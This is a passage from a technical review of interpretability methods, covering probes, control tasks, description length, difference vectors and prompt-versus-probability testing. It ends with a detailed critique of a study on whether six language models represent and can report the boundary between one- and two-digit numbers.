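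High selectivity can also mislead, because the real task may offer shortcuts that the control task does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But when every request occurs only once, a classifier can only guess the random labels of new requests, so control accuracy will be about 50%. Any classifier with 94% accuracy on the real task then has a selectivity of about 44 points, even if it only counts words. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

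One solution is to compare the probe with a control that can learn only from the suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Choo and colleagues instead control for topic when designing their data. Each scenario they wrote contains one request from each of the eight classes, so knowing the scenario doesn't help to predict the class.

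### Description length

Accuracy also hides how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by asking how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of categories. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on:

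length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label, and the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Suppose there are 1,600 two-way labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 after being trained on 100 of them, the total is about 211 bits. If it stays at chance until it has been trained on 800, the total is about 859 bits, even though the final probe is equally good in both cases.

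Description length gives sensible results where accuracy fails. On ELMo's starting vectors, which contain no context, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the parts of speech. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the parts of speech in all ten. Description length depends on the size of the dataset and the number of categories, so it can only be used for comparisons on the same data.

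### Replacing the hidden states with something simpler

Another way to check a result is to keep the classifier and change its input. A word-only baseline uses only the words and short phrases in each request. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states may provide no useful information beyond the presence of words such as "book". In a similar test, the researcher assigns each word a random vector and averages the vectors over the sentence. The average reflects which words occur but contains no information about their meaning or order.

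A sentence embedding is a stronger baseline. It is a single vector from a separate model trained to represent the meaning of a text. Choo and colleagues use embeddings from a model called E5. If a classifier does as well with E5 embeddings as the probe does, the category follows from the general meaning of the request, and we would expect to find it in the language model too. The probe's result would still be correct, but we would learn little from it about that language model in particular.

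Testing a probe on an untrained network shows how much of its accuracy comes from the architecture and the input. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through layers with random weights, and a linear probe on the output still reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. Random layers can preserve a lot of information about words without having learned anything from context. The difference in selectivity was clearer, at 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov also found a clear difference between trained and random layers in description length. Cárdenas Piepereit used an untrained copy of only one of the three models studied, because the other two were too large for the available memory.

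In deceptive items, the wording suggests the wrong label. In one of Choo and colleagues' examples, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is already in the request. On 220 such requests, the probes beat the best baseline by about 20 to 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that the probes don't simply rely on keywords, although a language model wrote the requests, so the test covers only the misleading cues that model produced.

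### Difference vectors and modal categories

A lighter method does without a trained classifier. The researcher takes pairs of sentences from two categories, subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, and averages the results:

v̄ = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

To classify a new pair, the researcher computes r · v̄ for both sentences and assigns the one with the higher value to the "plus" category. Unlike training a probe, this method does not involve adjusting weights to classify the training items correctly.

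It can nevertheless fit its own training pairs too well. If vᵢ is the difference for pair i, then

vᵢ · v̄ = (1/n) (‖vᵢ‖² + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other pairs j

The first term is always positive. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated differences are often nearly perpendicular, which makes the other terms small. The difference vector would then classify every training pair correctly, even if someone had swapped the labels at random. Difference vectors therefore need to be tested on new items just as much as probes do.

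*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study modal categories, which concern whether an event is possible. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is nonsensical, which the paper calls "inconceivable". Earlier studies had compared the probabilities that models assign to such sentences and concluded that these probabilities were a poor guide to the category. That left open whether the models represented the distinction internally.

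The researchers computed a vector for each pair of categories in eleven models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma. They used the hidden state at the final full stop and chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn for testing. All the vectors came from one dataset, in which impossible events break physical laws and nonsensical ones put an abstract thing where a concrete one belongs.

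They then tested the vectors on three other datasets with different kinds of violation, such as a person born with wings or a laptop that buys a teacher. "The laptop bought the teacher" has the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so word counts can't distinguish them. In other pairs, the nonsensical sentence sounded more natural, for example because a microscope rather than a traveller funded scientific research.

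In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, averaged over models and datasets. They also beat random directions and the directions in which hidden states vary most. Sentence probability did well on the reordered sentences but was systematically wrong on those with misleading word associations. In the smaller models, results were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable sentences from nonsensical ones.

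These accuracies are for choosing between two sentences, which is easier than labelling one. Suppose the values of r · v̄ in each category follow a bell curve, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart. Comparing a random sentence from each category will give the right answer 92% of the time, but a cut-off midway between the averages will label only 84% of single sentences correctly. Comparing the 92% with a model's accuracy at labelling single sentences would therefore overstate the report gap.

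Lepori and colleagues also tested individual sentences against human judgements. They measured each sentence along three of the vectors and trained a logistic regression to predict how many people would choose each category, leaving out the sentence under test. Below are the shares of people who called four of the events possible, next to the shares predicted from Gemma 2 9B's difference vectors and from its sentence probabilities:

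| Event | People | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors match the human judgements much more closely, including some of the uncertainty about staying awake for five days. But the study doesn't show that the models were unable to name the categories, because nobody asked them to. A sentence's probability is a poor substitute for a verbal report because it also depends on how common the words are and how natural the sentence sounds.

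### Decodable and used

Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its accuracy can't show whether the model uses the same information. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of the method. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, a probe with the weights (1, 0) would classify every input correctly using only the first dimension, which the readout ignores.

Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the model encodes a property only incidentally.

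To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change its hidden states and observe how its behaviour changes. The early results that Belinkov reviews are mixed. In one study, adjusting the states in the direction indicated by a probe improved a model's performance on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they found. High probe accuracy before the removal did not reliably predict a large loss in performance.

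Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that their vectors can affect what a model writes. They multiplied a difference vector by five and added it to the hidden states of two small models during generation. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a..." with phrases such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". When they added the vector for impossible events, its continuations included "new song" and "snake". This shows that adding a large multiple of the vector changes the output, but not that the model relies on that direction during ordinary generation.

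Researchers can establish a dissociation without evidence that the model uses the distinction, but they need that evidence for the stronger claim that the model knows a category it can't name.

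## Asking the model for the category

To establish a dissociation, a researcher also has to show that the model fails to name the category. How often it fails depends on the form of the question, because every form requires something besides knowing the category. A model whose representations separate 7 from 12 may fail because it can't tell which property of 7 the researcher has in mind, or because it struggles with lettered options. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) calls these extra requirements task demands, a term from developmental psychology. Babies of six to nine months look at an object when someone names it, well before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

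### From free naming to comparing probabilities

These are six ways to test for the category, roughly from most to least demanding:

| Task | Example | What the model has to do | Verbal report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free naming | "What kind of number is 7?" | Find the relevant property and name it | Yes |
| Stating the rule | "What separates 4, 7 and 9 from 12, 15 and 18?" | Put the rule into words | Yes |
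| Classification with definitions | "One-digit numbers have one numeral and two-digit numbers have two. Which kind is 7?" | Apply a given rule and write the label | Yes |
| Classification with examples | "4: one digit. 12: two digits. 7:" | Work out the rule from examples and write the label | Yes, if the labels describe the category |
| Forced choice | "Does 7 have (A) one digit or (B) two digits?" | Pick a description | Yes |
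| Comparing completions | Is "7 has one digit" more probable than "7 has two digits"? | Assign probabilities to text | No, only behaviour |

A failure at free naming is hard to interpret. A model that describes 7 as "odd" or "prime" is correct, and it may well be able to say "one-digit" too. Asking for the rule that separates the two groups in the table narrows the question, but "small and large" is still a correct answer.

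The choice of labels matters when the model classifies from examples. If the examples call the numbers "foo" and "bar", the model might classify 7 correctly by matching it to the most similar example, which doesn't require it to put the distinction into words. I count that as behaviour, like picking the larger of two numbers.

To compare completions, researchers read off the probabilities that the model gives to two pieces of text, without asking it a question. If the model gives "7 has one digit" the higher probability but fails the forced choice, the distinction does affect its output, and the difficulty probably lies in answering the question.

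The order is only approximate, because forced choice gets harder when the wrong options closely resemble the right one. Hu and Frank suggest this is one reason West and colleagues (2024) found models better at producing answers than at choosing them.

### Scoring the answers

Free answers can be worded in many ways. For 7, a model might write "single-digit", "below ten" or "a units number". A short list of accepted answers will miss some correct ones, and a broad list might include "small", which is a different category. Hu and Frank read the free answers to one set of reasoning problems and sorted them by hand, which is slow but avoids both errors.

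The researcher also has to decide how the model's words are chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 0.45 and the wrong label 0.55 on every item. Its accuracy is 0% with greedy decoding and about 45% with sampling. If the two probabilities are swapped, the scores become 100% and about 55%. Greedy decoding can therefore make a slight preference look like complete ignorance or mastery.

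To avoid interpreting free text, many researchers compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. But if the model would have started with a phrase such as "The answer is", both letters have tiny probabilities, and the more probable one may not be the letter the model would eventually write. Wang and colleagues (2024) reported such mismatches in instruction-tuned models, which are given extra training in following requests. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore ended their prompts with "My answer is" and measured the probabilities after that.

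An option can also get the highest score because its wording is common or short. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, only one of which in each pair followed the norms of standard Ukrainian. Some pairs tested the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone, which is on average 0.46 tokens longer than the ordinary form. The models gave the correct sentence the higher total probability in only 15.3% of these pairs. Dividing each total by the number of tokens raised this to 32.3%, but it also lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%.

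Another correction subtracts the score that the option gets when the prompt leaves out the item:

corrected score = log P(option | question about 7) − log P(option | same question without a number)

This removes any preference for the wording that the model has before it sees the number.

Base models, trained only to continue text, are harder to question. They lack the chat format of instruction-tuned models, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins, so they may well continue a question with another question. Examples in the prompt help because they turn the task into continuing a pattern. But if an instruction-tuned model gets the chat format and a base model gets plain text, as in the study by Song and colleagues, a difference between them could come from the format as well as the training.

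### How position bias can hide a report

Suppose a model gives an option 3 extra logits for being listed first and 0.2 for being the correct category. When one of two options has a logit d higher than the other, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−d).

| | Advantage of the correct option, in logits | Probability of the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option first | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 0.961 |
| Correct option second | −3 + 0.2 = −2.8 | 0.057 |
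| Average of the probabilities | | 0.509 |
| Average of the logits | 0.2 | 0.550 |

Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.51, which looks like chance, while averaging the logits first gives 0.55. They differ because probabilities barely move when they are close to 0 or 1. A small signal s shifts a probability p by about s × p(1 − p). For a signal of 0.2 logits, the shift is 0.05 when p is 0.5, but only 0.009 when a 3-logit position bias has pushed p to 0.953. Much stronger signals can be almost hidden in the same way. With a position bias of 6 logits and a category signal of 1 logit, averaging the probabilities gives 0.503, while averaging the logits first gives 0.731.

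Cacioli averaged the probabilities, which could hide a weak report in Mistral's chance-level answers. Averaging the logits from the same runs would show whether one is there.

Accuracy depends on the same choice. If the 0.2-logit signal is present on every item, the model in the example still picks the first option every time. Scoring the two orders separately, as Hu and Frank did for grammar questions, gives an accuracy of 50%. Song and colleagues instead average the log-probability differences over both orders and take the option that the average favors, which would give 100%. Both numbers are useful, because the 50% describes the answers a user would see and the 100% shows that information about the category reaches the output.

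Babarytskyi and colleagues asked 19 models which sentence in each pair was correct, presenting each pair in both orders. Ten of the models picked the same sentence in both orders less than 5% of the time. One of those ten had 12 billion parameters, whereas an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion picked the same sentence for about two thirds of the pairs. The researchers conclude that, for the inconsistent models, a prompted score measures only a preference for the first or second position.

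That conclusion seems too strong, because they averaged the log-probability differences over both orders, which cancels a constant position bias. The 19 models averaged 83.8% accuracy on subject-verb agreement. Even if the other nine models made no mistakes, the ten inconsistent ones must have averaged about 69%. At least some of them therefore probably had a weak report masked by a strong position bias.

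Counterbalancing doesn't cancel a preference for the wording of an option. Suppose a model favours "two digits" by 0.5 logits for every number, and again has a category signal of 0.2. It then favours "two digits" by 0.3 logits for 7 and by 0.7 for 12, so it gives the same answer to both, although the strength of its preference depends on the category. Cacioli describes Llama's curve as a gradient that never crosses 0.5, which a wording preference could produce. Comparing the scores between categories, as well as against 0.5, would help to detect it.

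### Prompting against probabilities: the early results

Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing the same ability. For example, a researcher can check whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered this question perfectly would give each word the same probability in both cases.

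They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. There were four tasks, each with three wordings of the question:

- predicting the last word of 606 texts
- choosing the more plausible of two endings for 395 sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
- judging the grammar of the sentences in 735 pairs, one sentence at a time
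- choosing the better sentence in each of the same pairs

Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The prompted answers matched the probabilities less well when the question was less like ordinary next-word prediction. All the models that beat chance on grammar were more accurate when given both sentences together.

One exception was a small trial in Chinese, where GPT-3.5 scored about 80% when asked to compare sentences but only 60% when judged by the probabilities it assigned them. The prompts also contained no examples, and adding some might have narrowed the usual gap between the two methods. Hu and Levy still seem right to conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

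Hu and Frank then tested whether task demands reduce weaker models' performance more, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared free answers with choices between given answers on digit-pattern puzzles and trick questions. One trick question asked what a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, and the correct answer is $1.50. For word prediction and grammar, they compared the models' answers to prompts with probabilities measured directly.

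The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage was smaller in larger models. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the advantage in log odds, which treats a gap between 98% and 99% as about equal to one between 43% and 60%. This keeps the gap from shrinking just because both scores are close to 100%. The effect of size was statistically significant on three of the four tasks, though barely for grammar (p = 0.046), but not on the trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In OLMo 7B, an open model tested at ten points during training, the less demanding method also revealed abilities earlier.

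These results matter for the digit study because its models have 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, and models of that size could easily fail to report a category because of task demands. But Hu and Frank tested only base models, and five of the six models in the digit study are instruction-tuned, so answering a question may be less demanding for them.

### Correct answers without introspection

Song and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 newer open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 pairs of sentences and eight wordings of the question. All the models did better than chance with both methods. Probabilities were more accurate than prompts in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and less accurate in models of that size or larger.

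Even when both methods were accurate, they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, and a kappa of 0.25 raises this only to 86.5%.

The researchers also tested whether models answer by consulting their own probabilities, which would be a form of introspection. If model A does this, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model B. The comparison is necessary because models trained on similar text tend to prefer the same sentences, so A's answers could match its own probabilities without introspection. The study therefore included versions of OLMo trained on the same data in different orders.

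The study found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, once the researchers accounted for how similar the models were. On the 294 pairs with enough disagreement to be informative, the average correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result for Wikipedia sentences, news, nonsense and random strings of words.

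A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the separation researchers found in its hidden states. A model could answer that 7 has one digit from facts it learned about numbers, even if the extra distance between its representations of 9 and 10 plays no part in the answer. Naming a number's category doesn't require introspection either, since the question is about the number, not the model.

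This null result concerns models without special training for the task. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. The fine-tuned models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophantic behaviour, and for some properties of longer responses they did no better than a simple guess.

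### What changed by 2026

Newer models can do better when asked, so the results from 2023 and 2024 are now best treated as historical. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters on emphasis that depends on context. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak used 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type.

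When judged by comparing sentence probabilities, every model did better than chance, and the smaller models did worse when asked. But the largest Gemma 4 model reached 95.3% with one of the forced-choice prompts, far above its accuracy by probability. Pasternak suggests that comparing probabilities is less reliable because models rarely emphasize words without being prompted to, so both sentences have low probabilities. In a forced choice, the prompt already contains the emphasis.

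To test this, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for forced choice, and the number of cases in which forced choice did significantly better rose from five to twelve. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about single sentences was near chance. A researcher using only those questions would have concluded that even the best models couldn't report the distinction.

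Other recent studies found cases where probabilities do worse than prompting. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined inferences such as reading "some" as "not all". In nearly all cases, models drew these inferences less often when measured by probability than when prompted. On the Ukrainian vocative, models scored 32.5% when asked and 15.3% when measured by probability. A model's probabilities reflect what people usually write, which can differ from the category the researcher wants to measure.

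The claim that one method is generally better therefore no longer holds, but the methods still measure different things. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) treats the ability to judge a sentence as separate from having a grammatical distinction at all.

### When a failed report counts

A researcher should at least try several wordings that clearly name the category before counting a failure as evidence. Cacioli used three, but one of them, "small/large", describes digit count poorly, which leaves two. Song and colleagues used eight, which is a better example to follow.

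Each question also needs to be asked with the options in both orders. The results should include the answers in each order and the logits averaged over the two, so that readers can distinguish a model with no category signal from one whose signal is weaker than its position bias. The test needs enough items to rule out a weak ability to report the category. With 100 independent items, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%, which is too wide.

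Examples should come from both categories in equal numbers and appear in varied order. Otherwise the model may copy a superficial pattern, as some of Yuchi and colleagues' models seem to have done after a single example. The test items should not appear among the examples. A handful of examples is a reasonable minimum, though *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) used up to 500.

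Finally, the model has to answer correctly in the same format for an easy category, such as whether a carrot is a vegetable or a vehicle. If it fails, the researcher needs a different format. Cacioli partly checked this by asking models which of two numbers is larger. Phi and the base version of Llama answered at chance, choosing purely by position, so their failure to report digit count is very weak evidence about the category. Mistral and the instruction-tuned Llama were almost perfect, which makes their failures to report digit count more convincing. But choosing the larger number doesn't involve matching a number to a worded label, and these models could still have trouble with that step.

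## Number length: a boundary in six models that two of them report

The digit study is a good example because Cacioli measured both the hidden states and the answers of six models, and published enough data for readers to check the conclusions. There is fairly strong evidence that the models separate shorter numbers from longer ones, but much weaker evidence that four of them can't name the difference.

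### The models and the two tests

Five of the models are instruction-tuned: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 mini, the smallest at 3.8 billion parameters. The sixth is the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has not been instruction-tuned. Cacioli tested the step from one digit to two with the numbers 4 to 20, and the step from two digits to three with thirteen numbers from 70 to 130.

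Cacioli preregistered eight hypotheses, publishing them and the planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. Cacioli couldn't test several of the hypotheses because they concerned mistakes in comparing numbers, and four of the models made almost none.

Each model took a geometry test and an identification test, which used different sets of four carrier sentences. The table gives the main results. "Advantage" is the additive prediction's rank correlation with the measured distances minus the continuous prediction's, averaged over layers. "Added variance" is how much of the variance in the measured distances the boundary explains beyond what log-distance explains.

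| Model | Advantage at 10 | Advantage at 100 | Added variance at 10 | "One digit or two digits?" | "Which is larger?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.063 | 0.279 | 17.4% | Sharp step at 10 | At least 99.9% |
| Qwen | 0.035 | 0.162 | 7.9% | Step at 11–12 | At least 99.9% |
| Llama | 0.023 | 0.319 | 5.0% | Gradual change, never crosses 0.5 | At least 99.9% |
| Mistral | 0.060 | 0.268 | 14.5% | About 0.5 throughout | At least 99.9% |
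| Phi | 0.087 | 0.476 | 26.7% | About 0.5 throughout | Chance |
| Llama (base) | 0.032 | 0.305 | 6.7% | Uninformative | Chance |

### The boundary in the hidden states

In every model, the additive prediction fits better than the continuous one at all the "primary" layers used in the main analysis, which are roughly the middle half of the network. This advantage disappears in the layers before and after them. The step from 9 to 10 is 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps, while the same ratio at 15 is between 0.92 and 1.07.

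Phi has the smallest of these step ratios but the largest added variance. The two measures can differ because the ratio depends on a single pair of numbers, while the regression uses all 136 pairs. Phi's distances also follow magnitude less closely, which leaves more variance for the boundary to explain. Its best correlation with the continuous prediction is 0.60, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 in the other models.

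The advantage is much larger at 100. Cacioli puts the increase at 3.9 to 12.7 times (dividing the averages in the table gives 4.4 to 13.9) and attributes it to a bigger change in the written form. But the tests also differ in range. The first covers 4 to 20, a fivefold range, and the second covers 70 to 130, less than a twofold range. When magnitude varies less, a boundary effect of the same absolute size accounts for more of the differences in distance. For example, an extra 0.3 on the log scale is 19% of the widest gap in the first test but 48% of the widest gap in the second.

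Both predictions also fit the distances worse at 100 than at 10. The additive prediction's fit peaks at 0.32 to 0.68 for 100, depending on the model, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for 10. Something besides magnitude and length must affect many of the distances at 100, quite possibly the individual digits.

The main direction in which neighbouring hidden states vary turns by 82 to 90 degrees at the number 10. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a turn of this size may only mean that the directions on either side of 10 have little in common.

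### How well the controls work

At 15, where the number of digits stays the same, the continuous prediction fits better in all six models. At 150, the additive prediction has a small advantage of 0.012 to 0.042. Cacioli suggests that the effect at 100 may extend into this range, and calls the advantage far smaller than those at 10 and 100. But in two models it isn't far smaller than the advantage at 10. Llama's advantage is 0.017 at 150 and 0.023 at 10, and Mistral's is 0.042 and 0.060. An advantage of a few hundredths can evidently appear without any change in length, so for these two models the step ratios and the regression are better evidence than the comparison of correlations.

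Cacioli used 18 temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with the line between cold and hot at about 22°C, to test whether a category that exists only in meaning is enough to produce a boundary. The continuous prediction fit better in every model, by 0.009 to 0.069. Cacioli concludes that knowing the difference between hot and cold isn't enough to produce a boundary in this setting, but concedes that the line between them is fuzzy.

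A more serious problem with the test is that the written format changes within both categories. The cold temperatures include negative and positive numbers, and the hot ones run from two digits to three. If the models respond strongly to format, as the main result suggests, these changes could easily hide a weaker effect of meaning. In four of the six models, the additive prediction did less badly at 22 than at 43, a control position with no special meaning. The difference is largest in Qwen (−0.009 at 22 and −0.063 at 43). This is only a slight hint of an effect of meaning, because the two tests used different temperature ranges. The log formula also can't apply to temperatures at or below zero, so how demanding the additive prediction was depends on what replaced the formula.

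Cacioli gave 17 invented words, including "blicket" and "glorp", the positions 1 to 17 to match the numbers 4 to 20. Without information about the order, the words showed no boundary between the sixth and seventh positions. When the prompt listed them in order, the additive prediction gained an advantage of 0.004 to 0.017. Cacioli describes this as 3 to 10 times smaller than the effect for real numbers and concludes that the written form of numbers amplifies a weak effect of order.

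This comparison is misleading, because the two tests can produce very different advantages. Adding 1 to the baseline distance is a large change for the numbers, whose log-distances never exceed 1.61, but a small one for the invented words, whose differences in position run from 1 to 16. With ordinary correlations and an added distance of 1 in both tests, hidden states that followed the additive prediction perfectly would give it an advantage of about 0.10 for the numbers and 0.004 for the words. The small advantage for the words therefore doesn't show that their boundary effect is small. Any boundary effect for the words is also hard to explain, because nothing in the prompt divides the sixth word from the seventh.

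The base model's boundary effect is slightly larger than that of the instruction-tuned Llama, with an advantage of 0.032 compared with 0.023 and a step ratio of 1.71 compared with 1.57. Instruction tuning therefore didn't create the effect in Llama.

### Length, first digit or spelling

The numbers above the two boundaries, 10 to 20 and 100 to 130, all begin with 1 except 20. The numbers below the boundaries begin with 4 to 9. The extra distance could therefore reflect the first digit instead of the length. The controls at 15 and 150 don't rule this out, because all the numbers in those tests begin with 1. A control at 20 or 30 would be more useful, since the first digit changes there and the length doesn't.

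Similarity in spelling is another candidate. One can measure it by counting the characters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one number into another. Turning 9 into 10 takes two edits, and turning 10 into 11 takes one. Across the numbers 4 to 20, 60 of the 66 pairs that cross the boundary are two edits apart, and 61 of the 70 pairs within a category are one edit apart, so this measure agrees with the boundary term on 121 of the 136 pairs. There is also independent reason to take spelling seriously, because Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, prompted models to judge the similarity of numbers and found that they blend numerical similarity with similarity between strings.

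*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion study by the same author, partially replicates the result with a different set of numbers. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice is proportional to the magnitude, and the study tests whether something similar holds in language models. It covers 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in the same versions of Llama and Mistral. Digit count accounts for 8–15% of the variance in distance on its own, and log-magnitude for 55–63%. The two-digit numbers begin with every digit from 1 to 9, so a special effect of the first digit 1 is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, every number with more than one digit, except 15, ends in 0, which is a separate flaw. A list that varied both the first and last digits would address both problems.

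Llama provides the best evidence on the role of the tokenizer. It encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as single tokens, so nothing in its input marks 10 as longer than 9. Llama still shows the boundary effect, and its advantage at 100 is the second largest of the six models. Cacioli partly attributes the larger effect at 100 to an increase in token count under every tokenizer, but the study's list of tokens shows no increase for Llama. More tokens may still strengthen the effect at 10, where the two Llama models have the lowest added variance.

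Since Llama doesn't receive the characters inside a token, it must have learned from text to group 10 with 11 and 12 more than with 8 and 9. It could do this without a concept of a digit, because one-digit and two-digit numbers tend to appear in different contexts. The distinction can be real either way, but the geometry alone can't show whether the models represent "has two digits" or a looser similarity between numbers that people write and use alike. A test with number words would help, and Cacioli preregistered one for the Weber study but postponed it.

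### What the models answered

For the identification test, Cacioli fitted a curve to the probability of the higher category as the number increased. A model passed if its curve crossed 0.5 within one step of 10. The published results use the wording about digit count, which gave the clearest results across models, so this choice favoured the models.

Gemma's answers switch sharply at exactly 10. Qwen also succeeds, but its answers switch at 11 or 12, so it tends to call 10, and perhaps 11, a one-digit number, even though its hidden states have their boundary at 10. Llama's probability changes gradually without crossing 0.5, and Mistral's and Phi's stay near 0.5. The base model has no chat format, and Cacioli treats its answers as uninformative. At 100, again only Gemma and Qwen succeed.

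Llama, Mistral and the base model didn't switch under any of the three wordings. Phi's and Gemma's curves had crossing points, but these differed by more than two steps between wordings. Only Qwen's stayed in nearly the same place. A shift isn't necessarily an error, because one of the wordings was "small/large", and "large" doesn't have to start at 10.

If the geometry helped the models name the category, one might expect models with a stronger boundary effect to switch their answers more sharply. The rank correlation between the two was −0.14 (p = 0.79). Cacioli takes this as confirmation that the two are dissociated, but six models are far too few to show that. The correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant, and one of the six slopes comes from the base model's uninformative answers. Phi's result does show that a strong boundary in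 the hidden states doesn't guarantee a correct answer to this question, because Phi has the largest added variance but no switch when asked about digit count.

### Can four of the models really not report it?

The best reason for doubt comes from a test in the Weber study, in which the same version of Mistral had to say which of two numbers was larger, such as 47 or 83. It scored 50.0%, always favouring one position, whereas in the digit study it compared numbers correctly at least 99.9% of the time. Cacioli concluded from the Weber result that Mistral's instruction tuning hadn't given it a working way to turn its representation of magnitude into an answer. Cacioli ruled out a formatting problem because Llama had scored 99.9% with the same format, but a format that suits one model may not suit another.

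Other results in the Weber study suggest that the 50.0% understates what Mistral could do. Mistral was right on 74.8% of harder comparisons, such as "three dozen" with "twenty-eight". The study also reports near-perfect accuracy for both models in a separate experiment that included comparisons between digits. Without these other tests, Mistral would have looked like a model that represents magnitude but can't identify the larger number. The digit study makes the same kind of claim about length, on similar evidence.

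Small changes in a prompt can also have large effects on a model's answers to other questions about quantity. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, shown a list of ten identical items, answered 8 when the item was "apple", "cat" or "X" but correctly answered 10 when it was the digit 1 or 0. The larger 3B version answered 14 when the items were separated by spaces, but answered correctly when they were separated by line breaks or vertical bars. A researcher who tested only words separated by spaces could have concluded that these models can't count to ten.

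The two tasks in the digit study may also have allowed different amounts of position bias. Cacioli reports strong position biases in the comparison task too, but its results were almost perfect when both orders were combined. Because the identification results are averages of probabilities, they may hide a signal about length in Mistral's answers.

A more basic gap is that the study included no open question such as "How many digits does 12 have?" All three wordings made the model match a number to a description and then pick the letter A or B. An instruction-tuned model with seven or eight billion parameters could plausibly answer the open question and still fail the version with letters. If Llama and Mistral did answer it correctly, the finding would be about multiple-choice questions rather than whether the models can name the category.

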